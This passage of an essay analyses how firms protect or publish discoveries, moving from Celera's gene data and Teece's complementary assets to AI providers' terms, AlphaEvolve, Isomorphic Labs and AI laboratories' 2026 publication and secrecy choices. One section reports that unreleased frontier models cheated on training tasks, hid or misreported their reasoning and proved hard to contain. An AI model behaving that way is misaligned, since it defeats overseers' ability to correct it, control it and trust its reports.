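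Celera controlled its data by contract. Anyone could see the data on its website or order a free disc after promising not to redistribute or commercialise them, and academics could publish research based on them. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to sell a product had to negotiate a licence. The customers knew that the data would soon be free, but Celera's head, Craig Venter, said they "didn't want to wait for it."

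In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2013), Williams measured what happened to these genes afterwards. Celera had held 1,682 of the 27,882 genes known when she wrote. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers linking it to a trait or disease, recorded how well scientists had established such links, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test using it. She compared Celera's genes with the 2,851 that the public project had sequenced in 2001.

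| Outcome | Celera's genes | Public genes from 2001 | Gap after adjusting for earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 0.33 papers |
| At least a tentative link to a trait by 2009 | 40.1% | 56.3% | 15.8 points |
| A well-established link by 2009 | 4.6% | 7.3% | 1.7 points |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% | 1.4 points |

The unadjusted gaps exaggerate Celera's effect. The public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams adjusted for this using the number of papers on each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000. The adjustment shrank the gap in papers by more than half and the gap in diagnostic tests by about two-fifths. She estimated the remaining loss at roughly 20 to 30%.

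Scientists may have known things about a gene that weren't in earlier papers, so she also followed the same genes over time. Research on a gene increased in the first year after the public project released it and stayed at the higher level. While Celera held a gene, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers a year on it than they otherwise would have. The average for all genes was 0.24 papers a year.

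Her cleanest test used only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict which group it fell into. The main difference between the groups was therefore that Celera controlled one of them for an extra year. Once both were public, scientists published about as many papers a year on each. But the genes released in 2003 remained less likely to have a known link to a trait through 2009, when her data end.

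The loss lasted because research on the later group started about a year late and then went at the normal speed, so it stayed about a year behind research on the earlier group. Williams could not reject the possibility that an extra year of control permanently sets research back a year. The gap between the two groups was statistically clear in only some years, so I would put more weight on the 20 to 30% loss, which all three methods broadly support, than on the exact length of the delay.

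In theory, Celera should have licensed its data to anyone with a good use for them, since both sides would have gained. Williams suggests several reasons why this often did not happen. Celera did not know what a product would cost its customer to develop, so it could ask for too much. Companies usually seem to have negotiated after doing the research, when they had already spent the money and had little bargaining power. To get a licence, they also had to reveal their idea to Celera, which was developing products of its own. Academics did not always understand the exemption meant for them, and one scientist wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

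The study's figures may overstate the loss to science as a whole, because some researchers may simply have switched to other genes. Celera was also applying for gene patents, and fear of these may have deterred people as much as the contract did. Williams does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers credit its arrival with speeding up the public project, which had originally planned to finish in 2005. She also compared contractual control with free public access, not with secrecy. A firm that cannot control a discovery by contract may keep it secret, which would presumably hold back other people's research more than Celera did.

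### What AI providers' terms do

When a company makes a discovery with a rented AI model, the provider's contract governs what each of them may do with it. Anthropic's consumer terms assign to the user all of Anthropic's rights, "if any", in what Claude produces. The qualifier matters because, under *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, output without a human author has no copyright to assign. The assignment still helps a customer who wants to keep the output as a trade secret, since Anthropic gives up any competing claim, but it depends on the customer complying with the terms.

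Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models. If an engineer asks Claude for a better training method and her employer uses it to train a rival to Claude, the employer may be in breach, even though Anthropic does not own the method. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had similar restrictions in the terms that Henderson and Lemley collected between 2023 and 2025. In 2024, Meta dropped its ban on using its models' output to improve other models, and instead required developers to put "Llama" in the names of models they built from its own.

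Providers also take rights from their customers. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 AI tools, collected in the first half of 2025. Under 73 of them, users gave the provider a licence to whatever they entered or uploaded. Of those licences, 45% lasted forever, and 71% let the provider pass its rights on to others. A copyright licence covers the user's words and not the idea behind them, but a chemist who uploads her notes under such terms may struggle to show that she took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Large companies can usually negotiate better terms, and the study left out products sold mainly through private contracts. Even then, a customer should ask what the provider's models may learn from its work. McCabe (2026) argues in *Shadow Derivatives* that lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from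 this accumulated learning.

### Can providers enforce them?

Henderson and Lemley doubt that the bans on building rival models would survive in court. The provider usually has no copyright in the output, so, like Genius, it would be using a contract to control material it does not own. Courts are also more suspicious of a company that sells only to customers who promise not to compete than of one that simply refuses to sell. Even valid bans do not bind a developer who gets the output from somebody else. Variant's *License to Distill*, a legal analysis from an investment firm, describes how users might sell their own conversations with Claude, for example through a browser plug-in.

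Providers may not want to test their terms in court. They trained their models on other people's websites, sometimes against those websites' terms, and a ruling that such terms are binding could hurt them more than it helped. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model developer had tried to enforce its terms by seeking damages or an injunction, though some had suspended accounts. The Reddit ruling weakens Henderson and Lemley's preemption argument, but it does not solve the problem that contracts don't bind outsiders.

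Events in 2026 suggest that enforcement is as much a practical problem as a legal one. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic later told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. If these allegations are true, the contract did not deter the people it was aimed at, and Anthropic had to rely on finding and closing the accounts.

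### A share of customers' discoveries

A provider could also ask for a share of what its customers discover, and *Aronson* shows that it would not have to own a discovery to be owed a royalty. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in February that OpenAI might pay for a drug company's use of its models and "get some royalty" in return. He added that it had no such partnerships at the time.

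Kevin Weil, a researcher at OpenAI, denied reports that the company would claim part of what ordinary users discovered. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, he said the company's finance chief had been talking about large organisations interested in licensing or partnerships. OpenAI has since agreed to work with the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Neither company answered The Daily Upside's request for comment for *OpenAI Teams with Novo Nordisk to Speed Prescription Drug Development*, so it is not known whether the deal includes a royalty.

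I am less sure than Albergotti (2026, *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*) that the proposal will fail. A drug company that can rent several good models at a fixed price has little reason to give up a share of its sales, but a start-up short of cash might accept, and so might a company that wants exclusive use of a model.

### The test cases

A contract protects a drug molecule well until the drug goes on sale. Only a few people need to see the structure, they are easy to identify, and each has a reputation to lose. After the launch, rivals can copy the drug, and the contract does not bind them.

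A contract is nearly useless for controlling a theorem, because a buyer who wants to apply the theorem will usually have to explain it to someone. The holder of an algorithm can keep control by running it on a server and giving customers only the answers. This can work for years, provided the answers reveal little about how the algorithm works and nobody can train a good imitation on them.

A firm can license a training or production method to a few partners, but a breach of the licence is about as hard to detect as infringement of a patent on the method. The firm can demand audits and choose partners that don't compete with it. If its only likely customers are its rivals, it has good reason not to license the method at all.

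## Using a discovery in-house instead of selling it

A firm that is afraid to license a method can still use it in-house. How much the firm earns this way depends on what else it owns, as the economist David Teece argued in a 1986 article about why inventors so often lose out to imitators. A revised version of the article, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, begins with the example of the CAT scanner.

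EMI, a British company that also made records and electronics, developed the CT scanner from the work of its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield, who shared a Nobel Prize for it in 1979. EMI brought the scanner to the United States in 1973. Hospitals had little experience with such complex machines and needed a lot of training and servicing, which EMI was not equipped to provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had the staff for this work. They copied the scanner's essential features and improved on them where they could. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which soon lost it to General Electric. In 1979 the collapse of its scanner business forced EMI into a takeover. Courts later upheld some of EMI's patent claims, and the company kept collecting royalties, but most of the profit had gone to its competitors.

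### When to own the complementary assets

EMI lacked what Teece called complementary assets. An inventor can easily contract for some of these, such as the equipment to make running shoes, which many factories have. Others are specialised, like the repair shops Mazda needed when it began selling cars with rotary engines. The owner of a specialised asset can hold out for most of the profit, or copy the invention and compete with the inventor.

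Teece's advice depends on how well the inventor can keep imitators out. A firm with strong protection can license its discovery without building a factory, as Universal Oil Products did with its methods of refining petroleum. A firm with weak protection that needs specialised assets should try to own them, or at least a share of them. But the firm gains nothing by trying if an imitator can build the same assets faster or more cheaply, and a small firm may not have the time or money.

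A discovery can also make the assets it depends on more valuable. A company that buys those assets before anyone else knows about the discovery can profit even if it has no right to exclude others from using it. For example, if a company's AI system found a better battery that needed an obscure mineral, the company could buy mines first and publish the recipe afterwards.

A large firm can protect an algorithm by running it only on its own computers. Teece used the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best way to use limited resources, as his example of an invention that is almost impossible to protect, but that applies to an algorithm that has been published.

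### When start-ups license and when they compete

Teece argued mostly from cases. Gans, Hsu and Stern tested similar ideas in *When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?* (2002), using 118 projects at small American research firms. Venture capitalists had funded 55 of the projects, and a federal grant programme had funded the other 63. The economists counted a firm as cooperating if it earned licensing revenue, sold its intellectual property or let another company acquire it. The other firms sold their products themselves.

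A start-up and an established company both gain from a deal, because they avoid competing and building duplicate factories. If the start-up has no patent, though, Arrow's disclosure paradox makes the deal risky for it. Gans and his colleagues therefore expected start-ups with patents to cooperate more often. They also expected more cooperation where start-ups would find it hard to acquire the complementary assets themselves.

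| | Start-up could readily control the assets | Assets were costly for the start-up to control |
|---|---|---|
| No patent | 4 of 28 cooperated (14%) | 4 of 13 cooperated (31%) |
| At least one patent | 18 of 52 cooperated (35%) | 14 of 25 cooperated (56%) |

After adjusting for other factors, a start-up with a patent was about 23 percentage points more likely to cooperate. More than half of the biotechnology projects ended in cooperation, compared with about a fifth of those in industrial equipment.

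The group that most resembles a small laboratory with an unpatentable molecule, in the top right of the table, contains only 13 projects. The measure of complementary assets came from managers' ratings. The patented projects might simply be the better ones, though the economists thought better projects would be more likely to be commercialized independently, which would hide an effect of patents rather than create a false one.

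Stern and Gans (2009), in *Competing for the Market and the Market for Ideas*, show that licensing speeds up sharply once the patent office has agreed to grant a patent. The invention has not changed, but the buyer now knows what rights it is getting. A start-up that cannot say which human conceived its molecule may never be able to give buyers that assurance, since a court could reopen the question of inventorship years after the grant.

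More importantly, the sample includes only projects that reached the market, so it leaves out any start-up that could neither find a partner nor afford to continue alone.

### Discoveries that nobody develops

Those missing projects are the main concern of de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2024), in *AI-Generated Inventions*. They imagined an AI system that invents at no cost. Society would hardly need patents to reward inventing, although somebody would still have to pay to build the system. But testing a product, setting up production and finding customers would cost as much as before. A company that paid for this work but couldn't exclude competitors would have to share the market with firms that hadn't paid for it, so it might not develop the invention.

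Their evidence comes from US government research. Before 1980 the government usually kept the patents on inventions it had paid for and licensed them only non-exclusively, so a company that developed one could not stop others from selling it. Companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25 to 30% where the government let companies keep the rights. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 allowed universities and public laboratories to patent such inventions and license them exclusively, and university licensing revenue then grew.

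This comparison probably exaggerates how much exclusivity matters. Companies had more reason to claim the rights to inventions they already planned to use, so the government's 28,000 would have included many that nobody wanted. Licensing revenue is also an imperfect measure of use, because a company may now pay for something it used to get free. Still, the gap is large and fits what one would expect investors to do.

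Secrecy could in principle restore exclusivity, since the owner of a secret can offer it to one developer. De Rassenfosse and his co-authors saw two obstacles besides Arrow's disclosure paradox. Some products, drugs above all, are too easy to reverse-engineer. Secrecy also makes it harder for buyers and sellers to find each other. A manufacturer can search published patents for something it needs, but the owner of a secret has to guess who might want the discovery and approach them.

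An integrated firm, which both invents and sells, does not have to find a buyer for its discovery or negotiate with one. De Rassenfosse and his co-authors accepted that such firms would suffer less from the lack of patents and might earn enough from selling their own AI inventions. But they also expected AI to push firms to specialise, because building a machine that invents takes very different skills from manufacturing and marketing its inventions. If they are right on both points, the firms best at making AI discoveries will often be poorly equipped to use them. They concluded that there was an "uneasy case" for allowing patents on AI inventions.

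A discovery is most likely to be neglected when it is expensive to develop. An improved algorithm may need no development, so an engineer can run it the same day. A better way to grow crystals needs a furnace and some trial runs, but a manufacturer can usually recover that expense through lower production costs, even if competitors eventually copy the method. A drug is more expensive to develop because it needs years of human trials.

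### Drugs and regulatory exclusivity

A drug company cannot keep a molecule secret once the drug is on sale. But it can run the trials itself and win approval, which brings protection that does not depend on patents.

Generic manufacturers can sell cheaply partly because they rely on the original company's trials instead of repeating them. By law, they must wait before doing so. The company that wins approval for the new drug gets this *regulatory exclusivity* whether a chemist or an AI system designed the molecule. The last column of the table shows the value of each exclusivity term, calculated with the formula used earlier for patents, a 10% discount rate and a constant yearly profit.

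| Medicine | Exclusivity from approval | What competitors cannot do meanwhile | Value at launch, in years' profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small-molecule drug, US | 5 years | Apply to sell a copy on the strength of the original trials | 3.9 |
| Drug for a rare disease, US | 7 years | Get the same drug approved for the same disease | 5.0 |
| New biological medicine, such as an antibody, US | 12 years | Get a copy approved on the strength of the original trials | 7.0 |
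| New medicine, EU | 10 years, or 11 with an important new use | Rely on the original trials (first 8 years) or sell a copy (all 10 or 11) | 6.3, or 6.7 |

The European term is worth as much as the certain patent in the earlier drug example, and the American term for biological medicines is worth more. For an ordinary pill in the United States, losing the patent cuts the value from 6.3 years' profit to 3.9, or slightly more because regulators need time to review the generic application. The earlier estimate of 1.7 years' profit holds only if competitors can start copying at launch. So a company is less likely to abandon an AI-made molecule than it would seem from comparing patents with secrecy alone, and even less likely if the molecule is an antibody. The EU has been revising these terms for future medicines.

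Exclusivity is weaker than a patent in two ways. It usually leaves competitors free to run their own full trials, which is expensive but possible for a drug that earns billions. It also begins only at approval, so during the ten years or so of testing, a competitor that learns the drug's structure can start its own trials and get the exclusivity if it finishes first. Secrecy helps early in this period but becomes harder to keep once the company recruits patients and reports results.

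The law professor Benjamin Roin argued in *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability* (2009) that companies already drop promising drugs that lack strong patent protection. Patent law excludes molecules that somebody has already described in print or that chemists would find obvious, but these molecules cost just as much to test as any others. According to Roin, companies discard such drugs in early screening, so the public never learns about them. Nobody can count them, because companies rarely publish their reasons for stopping a project. In 2010 the US Congress gave biological medicines 12 years of exclusivity, so Roin's argument now applies best to pills and to new uses for old drugs, which get only three years.

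A molecule that no human conceived would fail the same screening, so companies will probably start to routinely patent versions that their chemists have altered. Patients may then have to wait for the redesign and get the altered version, even when the original would have worked as well.

### AlphaEvolve

Google's AI system AlphaEvolve shows how well in-house use can work when a company already has the complementary assets. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*, published on 14 May 2025, introduced an agent in which language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. The agent keeps modifying the better programs and testing the results.

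One of its programs schedules tasks in Google's data centres, and Google did not need a patent or a buyer to benefit from it. Google Cloud says the program saves an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. The same percentage saving would be worth about $140 million a year to a company that spends $20 billion a year on computing, but $14,000 to one that spends $2 million.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later uses of the system. It proposed a circuit that engineers built into the next generation of Google's AI chips. It took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also made Spanner, one of Google's databases, write 20% less extra data to storage for each request.

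Some of these improvements may have no human inventor. Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, explains that the user supplies an existing algorithm and a goal, and the system searches for something better. The US Patent Office does not regard setting a goal as conception. However, Google would have improved its own data centres under any patent law, so AlphaEvolve is good evidence that in-house use is profitable, but not that the human-inventor rule leads firms to choose it.

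Google has no comparable way to use a better delivery route or a better model of a chemical reaction itself, so it rents out AlphaEvolve, the system that finds them. It opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and to all Google Cloud customers on 9 July 2026. FM Logistic, a transport company, used it to improve its routes by 10.4% and saves more than 15,000 kilometres a year. If each kilometre costs, say, $2, that saves the company about $30,000 a year. It would have been tedious for Google to discover and license thousands of such improvements one by one, and each customer can use its own improvement without telling anyone.

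### Isomorphic Labs

Drug design is the obvious field in which an AI company lacks the complementary assets, and Isomorphic Labs is raising money to build them. Demis Hassabis founded the company within Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2021. On 17 November 2026 it announced a $5 billion funding round, its second multibillion-dollar round in six months (Taylor, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*, 2026). Its three rounds since March 2025 total $7.7 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

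Isomorphic Labs describes its drug design engine, IsoDDE, as proprietary and uses it to design molecules, some with partners and some that it owns outright. It could have rented out the engine, as Google rents out AlphaEvolve. The company plans to spend part of its new funding on the staff and systems needed to take its own drugs into clinical trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It reported encouraging laboratory results in cancer and immune diseases but had not yet begun human trials.

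This is close to what Teece would advise a firm with weak protection to do. Successful biotechnology companies have long done the same with patented drugs, because a drug is worth far more after a successful trial. Isomorphic employs chemists who refine what the engine proposes, so it can probably name human inventors for most of its molecules. Its strategy seems to combine secrecy for the engine, which customers never see, with patents and regulatory exclusivity for the drugs. Few AI start-ups could follow this strategy, because few can raise $7.7 billion before their first trial.

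### Keeping the strongest models for internal use

The most far-reaching in-house use would be for a laboratory to keep its best AI model to itself, along with everything the model discovers. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported on 24 November that people inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether the companies should do this with future frontier models. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

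The reasons Mills reported were about safety. In internal tests, researchers found the models very hard to contain. The models had become better at cheating on the tasks used to train them, and some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Nobody in her account argued for internal use on the grounds that the models' discoveries could not be patented.

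Employees instead feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and release models that should stay inside the company. This makes sense because both companies earn money by giving customers access to their models. If they hold back their best model, they lose sales, and customers may move to a competitor.

Keeping a model internal makes commercial sense only if the laboratory can earn more by using the model than by renting it out. By Teece's reasoning, this seems unlikely in most fields, because an AI laboratory has no drug trials, chemical plants or delivery vans, and the companies that do would pay well for a strong model. AI research is the exception, because the laboratory already has the computing power, data and engineers to use a better training method immediately, and renting the model to competitors would help them find the same method. If laboratories ever hold back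 models for profit, they will probably do so first in AI research.

Outsiders would find the two motives hard to tell apart, since a laboratory could sincerely cite safety and still gain an advantage. The best evidence is how the laboratory uses the model internally. If it is worried about losing control, it should also restrict its own use and accept delays that cost it money. Its safety claim would be harder to believe if it ran the withheld model at full scale on its own research. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and pointed to delays in the early training of a recent model while the company improved security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

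Some of the people Mills spoke to favoured a compromise in which the companies keep their strongest models in-house and sell outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. A chemist might then buy a molecule or an answer without using the system that found it. This would reduce the risk that customers misuse the model, but not the risk that it escapes control inside the company. The company would also decide which problems the model works on and which results to sell.

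## What AI laboratories have published and what they have withheld

A laboratory can publish what its strongest model finds while keeping the model in-house. Anthropic and OpenAI published a great deal in 2026. TechRadar's *Sam Altman defends OpenAI's science blitz* reports that Altman refused to slow OpenAI's stream of scientific papers, which academics had called a "giant bomb". The lawyers had predicted that firms would hide discoveries the law doesn't protect. AI laboratories do hide things, but they started before their models were making discoveries, and the human-inventor rule explains little of this secrecy.

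### Training methods, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) ran to about 100 pages but left out the model's size, the computing power used to train it and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as pressing a reason as competition.

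OpenAI's engineers had devised the training method, so the human-inventor rule didn't prevent the company from patenting it. But a patent would have been hard to enforce, as with other training methods.

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google also patented it but does not seem to have sued anyone over it, and its competitor OpenAI built its GPT models on the design. In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had tightened its review of papers and was holding back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. One of the scientists said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

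In 2021 Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. When it published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, it described the method but withheld the code. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 through a website that limited the number of predictions and didn't let them test their own candidate drugs. Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company, was using AlphaFold 3 to design drugs. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and in November Google DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use. By then several other groups, including the Chinese company Baidu, had built their own versions from the published description, so withholding the code had given Google DeepMind a head start of only a few months.

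### What the laboratories published in 2026

OpenAI published a faster way to multiply very large matrices (grids of numbers) in October. On 24 November it added a proof that no method can do fundamentally better. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4. Mathematicians had previously reduced the exponent to about 2.37.

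The matrix multiplication methods that hold the theoretical speed records have usually been useless in practice, because they save work only on matrices far larger than anyone needs. If OpenAI's faster method is like them, the company lost nothing by publishing it. OpenAI would have much more reason to keep secret a method that saved 10% on matrices of ordinary size, because training an AI model consists largely of multiplying matrices.

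OpenAI released other papers the same day. They include a new algorithm for linear programming, according to the mathematician Gil Kalai, whom AIAIAI.FYI's *Research* page cites. Teece's example, the simplex algorithm, solves the same kind of problem, which companies face every day in planning factories and deliveries. OpenAI published the new algorithm, though it could have run it on its own servers and sold the answers.

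On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. An internal version of Claude had found the results. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards, but they expected the attack to improve.

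### The enzyme discovery

Anthropic set up a biology group in the spring of 2026 and announced the group's first discovery on 23 September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the discovery with CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, which scientists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in DNA. Claude had found enzymes associated with a similar pattern.

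MIT Technology Review's Japanese article *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* reports that a team of 950 Claude agents took 21 hours to find a pattern of repeats around a known enzyme. Anthropic believed nobody had described the pattern, though the agents did not find a new DNA sequence. Besides the Copenhagen scientist who recognised the work, other biologists objected to the company's tone. One wrote that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*.

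Public records cannot yet show whether Anthropic has applied for a patent on the discovery or whom it would name as the inventor. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so even one filed in the spring of 2026 would not appear until the autumn of 2027. Anthropic has until September 2027 to apply in the United States, but in Europe the announcement would count against any later application.

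A patent on the natural system would probably fail even if a person had found it. The Supreme Court ruled in the Myriad case that natural DNA cannot be patented, and in *Brenner v. Manson* (1966) it refused to allow patents on things with no known practical use. Patents become realistic when somebody turns a natural system into a tool. The University of California and the Broad Institute, for example, fought for years over patents on CRISPR as an engineered way to edit genes, not over the repeats in bacteria. If Anthropic's scientists design such a tool themselves, they can be its inventors, so the company probably gave up little by announcing the natural system early.

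Anthropic's description of the work could cause it more trouble. The company wrote that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists", whereas the Patent Office requires an inventor to contribute more than a general goal. Anyone challenging a patent on the original finding would quote that sentence. A firm counting on a patent would have emphasised its scientists' contribution, but Anthropic emphasised Claude's, which promotes Claude better.

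### Protein designs

A separate Anthropic project comes closer to the drug molecule test case. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes using Claude to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target and can be the starting point for a drug. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside laboratories tested the designs, and Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, but the rate varied from 90% for one target to zero for another.

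Unlike a natural enzyme, a newly designed protein can be patented if a person conceived it. Anthropic wrote that people contributed little beyond the initial prompt, so it may have nobody to name as the inventor. If the human-inventor rule leads to secrecy anywhere, it should do so in this case, but Anthropic announced the results and published the prompt.

Anthropic gave up little by doing so. Most of the targets were standard ones that protein designers use to compare their methods. One of the two newer targets, GDF-8, limits muscle growth and already interests drug companies, but a binder is only the first step towards a medicine. A better test would be whether Anthropic published a molecule that it planned to take through trials itself. Drug companies that design molecules with Claude may well be keeping theirs secret, and those molecules would not appear in Anthropic's publication record.

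### The cryptographic weaknesses

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told the Guardian of "well-attested rumours" that leading AI companies had made major discoveries in cryptography and not disclosed them. Uniting Now (2026) summarises the Guardian's report of 28 November in *AI Labs Reportedly Sitting on "Bombshell" Revelations That Could Cause Global Chaos*.

Four days later, three US federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that one of the three, the National Security Agency, also issued its own notice that day, calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information."

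On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. The companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government. They did not name any algorithm, have restricted access to the findings, and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

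The companies gave security as their reason, and their conduct supports this. They told the government about the weaknesses and urged everyone to move to newer, unaffected encryption, giving up the chance to exploit the weaknesses quietly. Patent law had no bearing on the decision, as with any mathematical result.

Some of the companies' other choices are harder to explain. People who find security flaws commonly tell those responsible for the system first and publish the details after a fixed period, but the companies gave no date for publishing the details of the flaws they found. They also gave no reason for withholding the dates of discovery. Rivals might learn from those dates how quickly a strong model can find such a flaw, but outsiders could also use them to check whether the companies reported the flaws as promptly as they say they did.

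The secret may not last. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs", and other researchers now know there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027. Nobody knows how long secrets like this last on average. If the average is two years, there is a 75% chance that nobody else will have found this one by the end of June. If it is six months, the chance is 32%.

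### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, got access to internal Anthropic data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

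That reason could be about safety, competition or both. A company has reason not to help others go faster if it fears AI is advancing too fast, or if it wants to stay ahead. Anthropic has a great deal at stake commercially. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's October share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) says Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so a method that made all that computing 1% more productive would be worth about $8 billion.

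We can therefore infer little about Anthropic's motives from the redactions. Anthropic's decision to share the evidence with METR is more informative, because it shows that a firm can let outsiders check a claim without publishing the secret behind it. Readers still have to trust METR, and cannot look for mistakes it missed.

### Protection or usefulness

The table lists the reasons the companies gave, or that their staff reported, alongside what US law could have protected. Trade secret law could have covered each item while that item was secret.

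| Item | What the company did | Reason reported | What a patent could have covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's training details, 2023 | Withheld them | Competition and safety | Parts of the method, if an examiner did not consider them mere mathematics |
| Google DeepMind's "strategic" papers, 2025 | Delayed them | Competition | The same |
| Matrix multiplication, 2026 | Published it | None needed | Only a machine or process using it |
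| Lattice papers, 2026 | Published them | None needed | Nothing for the attack itself |
| Enzyme system, 2026 | Published it | To introduce a new research group | Only an engineered version with a known use |
| Protein binders, 2026 | Published the results | To show that Claude can speed up drug development | The molecules, if a person conceived them |
| Cryptographic weaknesses, 2026 | Disclosed only their existence | Security | Nothing |
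| Evidence behind METR's assessment, 2026 | Redacted most of it | It could accelerate other developers | Not the measurements, but perhaps some methods behind them |

No company in these cases cited the lack of patents as its reason for secrecy. This is weak evidence that they had other reasons, since a company would rather talk about safety than about what it can't patent. Their choices about what to publish are better evidence, because they withheld training methods that people had devised and might have patented, and published theorems and enzymes that nobody could patent.

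Anthropic's work on cryptography offers the clearest comparison. Within a week, the company published one set of mathematical weaknesses and refused to describe another, though unreleased Claude models had found both. The published attack does not break the encryption it concerns, while the unpublished weaknesses affect systems that people rely on now. The US government had also advised Anthropic on what to disclose about the unpublished weaknesses, so the circumstances of the two decisions differed somewhat. Even so, the difference in danger explains the decisions, and patent law cannot explain them because the law protected neither set.

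How useful a discovery would be to rivals explains most of the other cases. A competitor gains little from knowing that an enzyme sits near some repeats, but could use a better training method the week it was published. Anthropic and OpenAI published no method for training a stronger model alongside the discoveries described here, although AI now helps with much of their research.

This record has a large gap because outsiders don't learn of discoveries that are successfully hidden. We know about the cryptographic weaknesses only because the companies reported them to the government, which issued a warning. A laboratory whose model finds a cheaper way to train its successor has no duty to tell anyone. Some unpublished methods may well be AI-made discoveries that the laboratory could not patent. But it would probably have kept them secret even if it could have patented them, as OpenAI did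 with the methods its engineers devised for GPT-4.

### Why laboratories publish

Laboratories publish partly for prestige, so they announce results quickly. In July 2026 Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?*, notes that Alpöge announced the result in a tweet during the football World Cup final instead of writing a paper first. By 27 July the tweet had more than 39 million views. Any mathematician could check the counterexample, so the tweet was enough to establish his claim.

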